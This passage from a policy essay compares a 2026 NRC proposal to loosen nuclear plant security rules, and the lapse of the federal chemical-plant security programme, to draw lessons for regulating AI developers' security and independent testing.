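| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of protection | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the licensee's strategy needs |
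| Reliance on police or other outside forces | Can't replace the minimum number of responders | Can replace some responders, or all of them if the Commission approves |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a force-on-force exercise | Every year | Every three years |
| Review of the security programme | Every 24 months | At intervals that depend on risk |

Under the proposal, plants would still have to hold at least one full exercise a year, and to detect and stop the attackers in the design basis threat. Existing plants could keep their present arrangements. The proposal would also no longer require guards to take written exams or complete 40 hours of on-the-job training, and would let licensees decide how to train them.

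The agency expects the whole package to save about $45 million to $52 million a year. Spread over the country's 55 operating plants, that would be less than $1 million each, although some of the savings would come from other sites and from changes unrelated to guards. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) described the 253-page document as an "omnibus" because it covers so many loosely related subjects. The public had about 30 days to comment.

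The NRC (2026) said its proposal would focus on credible risks and let plants adopt new technology. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Some of the changes are easy to defend. The current rule sets a minimum level of lighting, for example, but modern sensors can detect an intruder without it. A fixed number of responders is also a crude measure, because eight might be enough at a compact plant with strong barriers while another plant needs 20.

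The Union of Concerned Scientists called the plan a throwback to the complacency that preceded September 11. Its nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, noted that the NRC had also recently abolished the security office it created after those attacks. His most serious objection is that guards, who must now prevent significant damage to the reactor core, would instead have to keep any radioactive release below a set dose. Lyman says this would allow attacks to cause a worse release than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC answers that existing reactors would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage, and that some new designs have no conventional core to damage. That explains why the agency wants a different measure, but not why the permitted dose should be so high.

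Lyman did welcome one part of the proposal, which would strengthen protection against the theft of a more enriched type of fuel that many experimental reactors would use. The NRC would therefore loosen some requirements but tighten those on theft, which is the closer parallel to stolen model weights.

The changes are more worrying together than most of them are separately. If a rule specifies a result and leaves the means to the company, the regulator has to test whether the company achieves it. The June proposal would remove requirements that an inspector can check by counting, such as the ten responders. In April the commissioners had already voted to let licensees run the exercises that would show whether fewer responders were enough. An AI regulator that wanted to replace RAND's lists of measures with performance-based requirements would need more independent testing.

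The rule doesn't seem to have become final by late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule, on the use of government test data in licence applications, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the president's 2025 order. The NRC could still change the security proposal in response to comments.

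### The chemical programme that expired

The programme for protecting chemical plants ended more abruptly. It set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access, for sites that held large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals. Each site wrote a security plan and worked with government inspectors to make it adequate. The law behind the programme expired in 2023 when Congress did not renew it, so CISA, which ran the programme, can no longer enforce the standards.

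Nobody had to show that the chemicals had become less dangerous. Owners presumably kept the fences they had already built, but they could now spend less on guards or training without breaking this rule. Plants also lost the programme's screening of staff and visitors against the government's terrorism watchlist, which a private company can't replace by spending more.

The programme had problems before it expired. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 government audit, which found that officials hadn't reviewed or updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Some of the companies thought the guidance no longer applied to them. A similar delay would be much worse for AI developers, because their attackers can acquire new abilities within months.

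An expiry date can make a new law easier to pass, and it forces legislators to look again at rules they wrote when they knew less, which will certainly be true of the first rules for AI security. But Congress could get most of this benefit by ordering a review after, say, three years and keeping the developers' duties in force until it voted to change them.

A permanent law wouldn't be enough by itself. The NRC's licensing powers have no expiry date, but the agency still interpreted the 2005 law as allowing it to turn force-on-force exercises over to licensees. A law for AI developers could leave the attacker's tools and methods to the regulator, but it should itself specify how often tests take place and require that the testers not work for the developer and that the regulator report the results to Congress.
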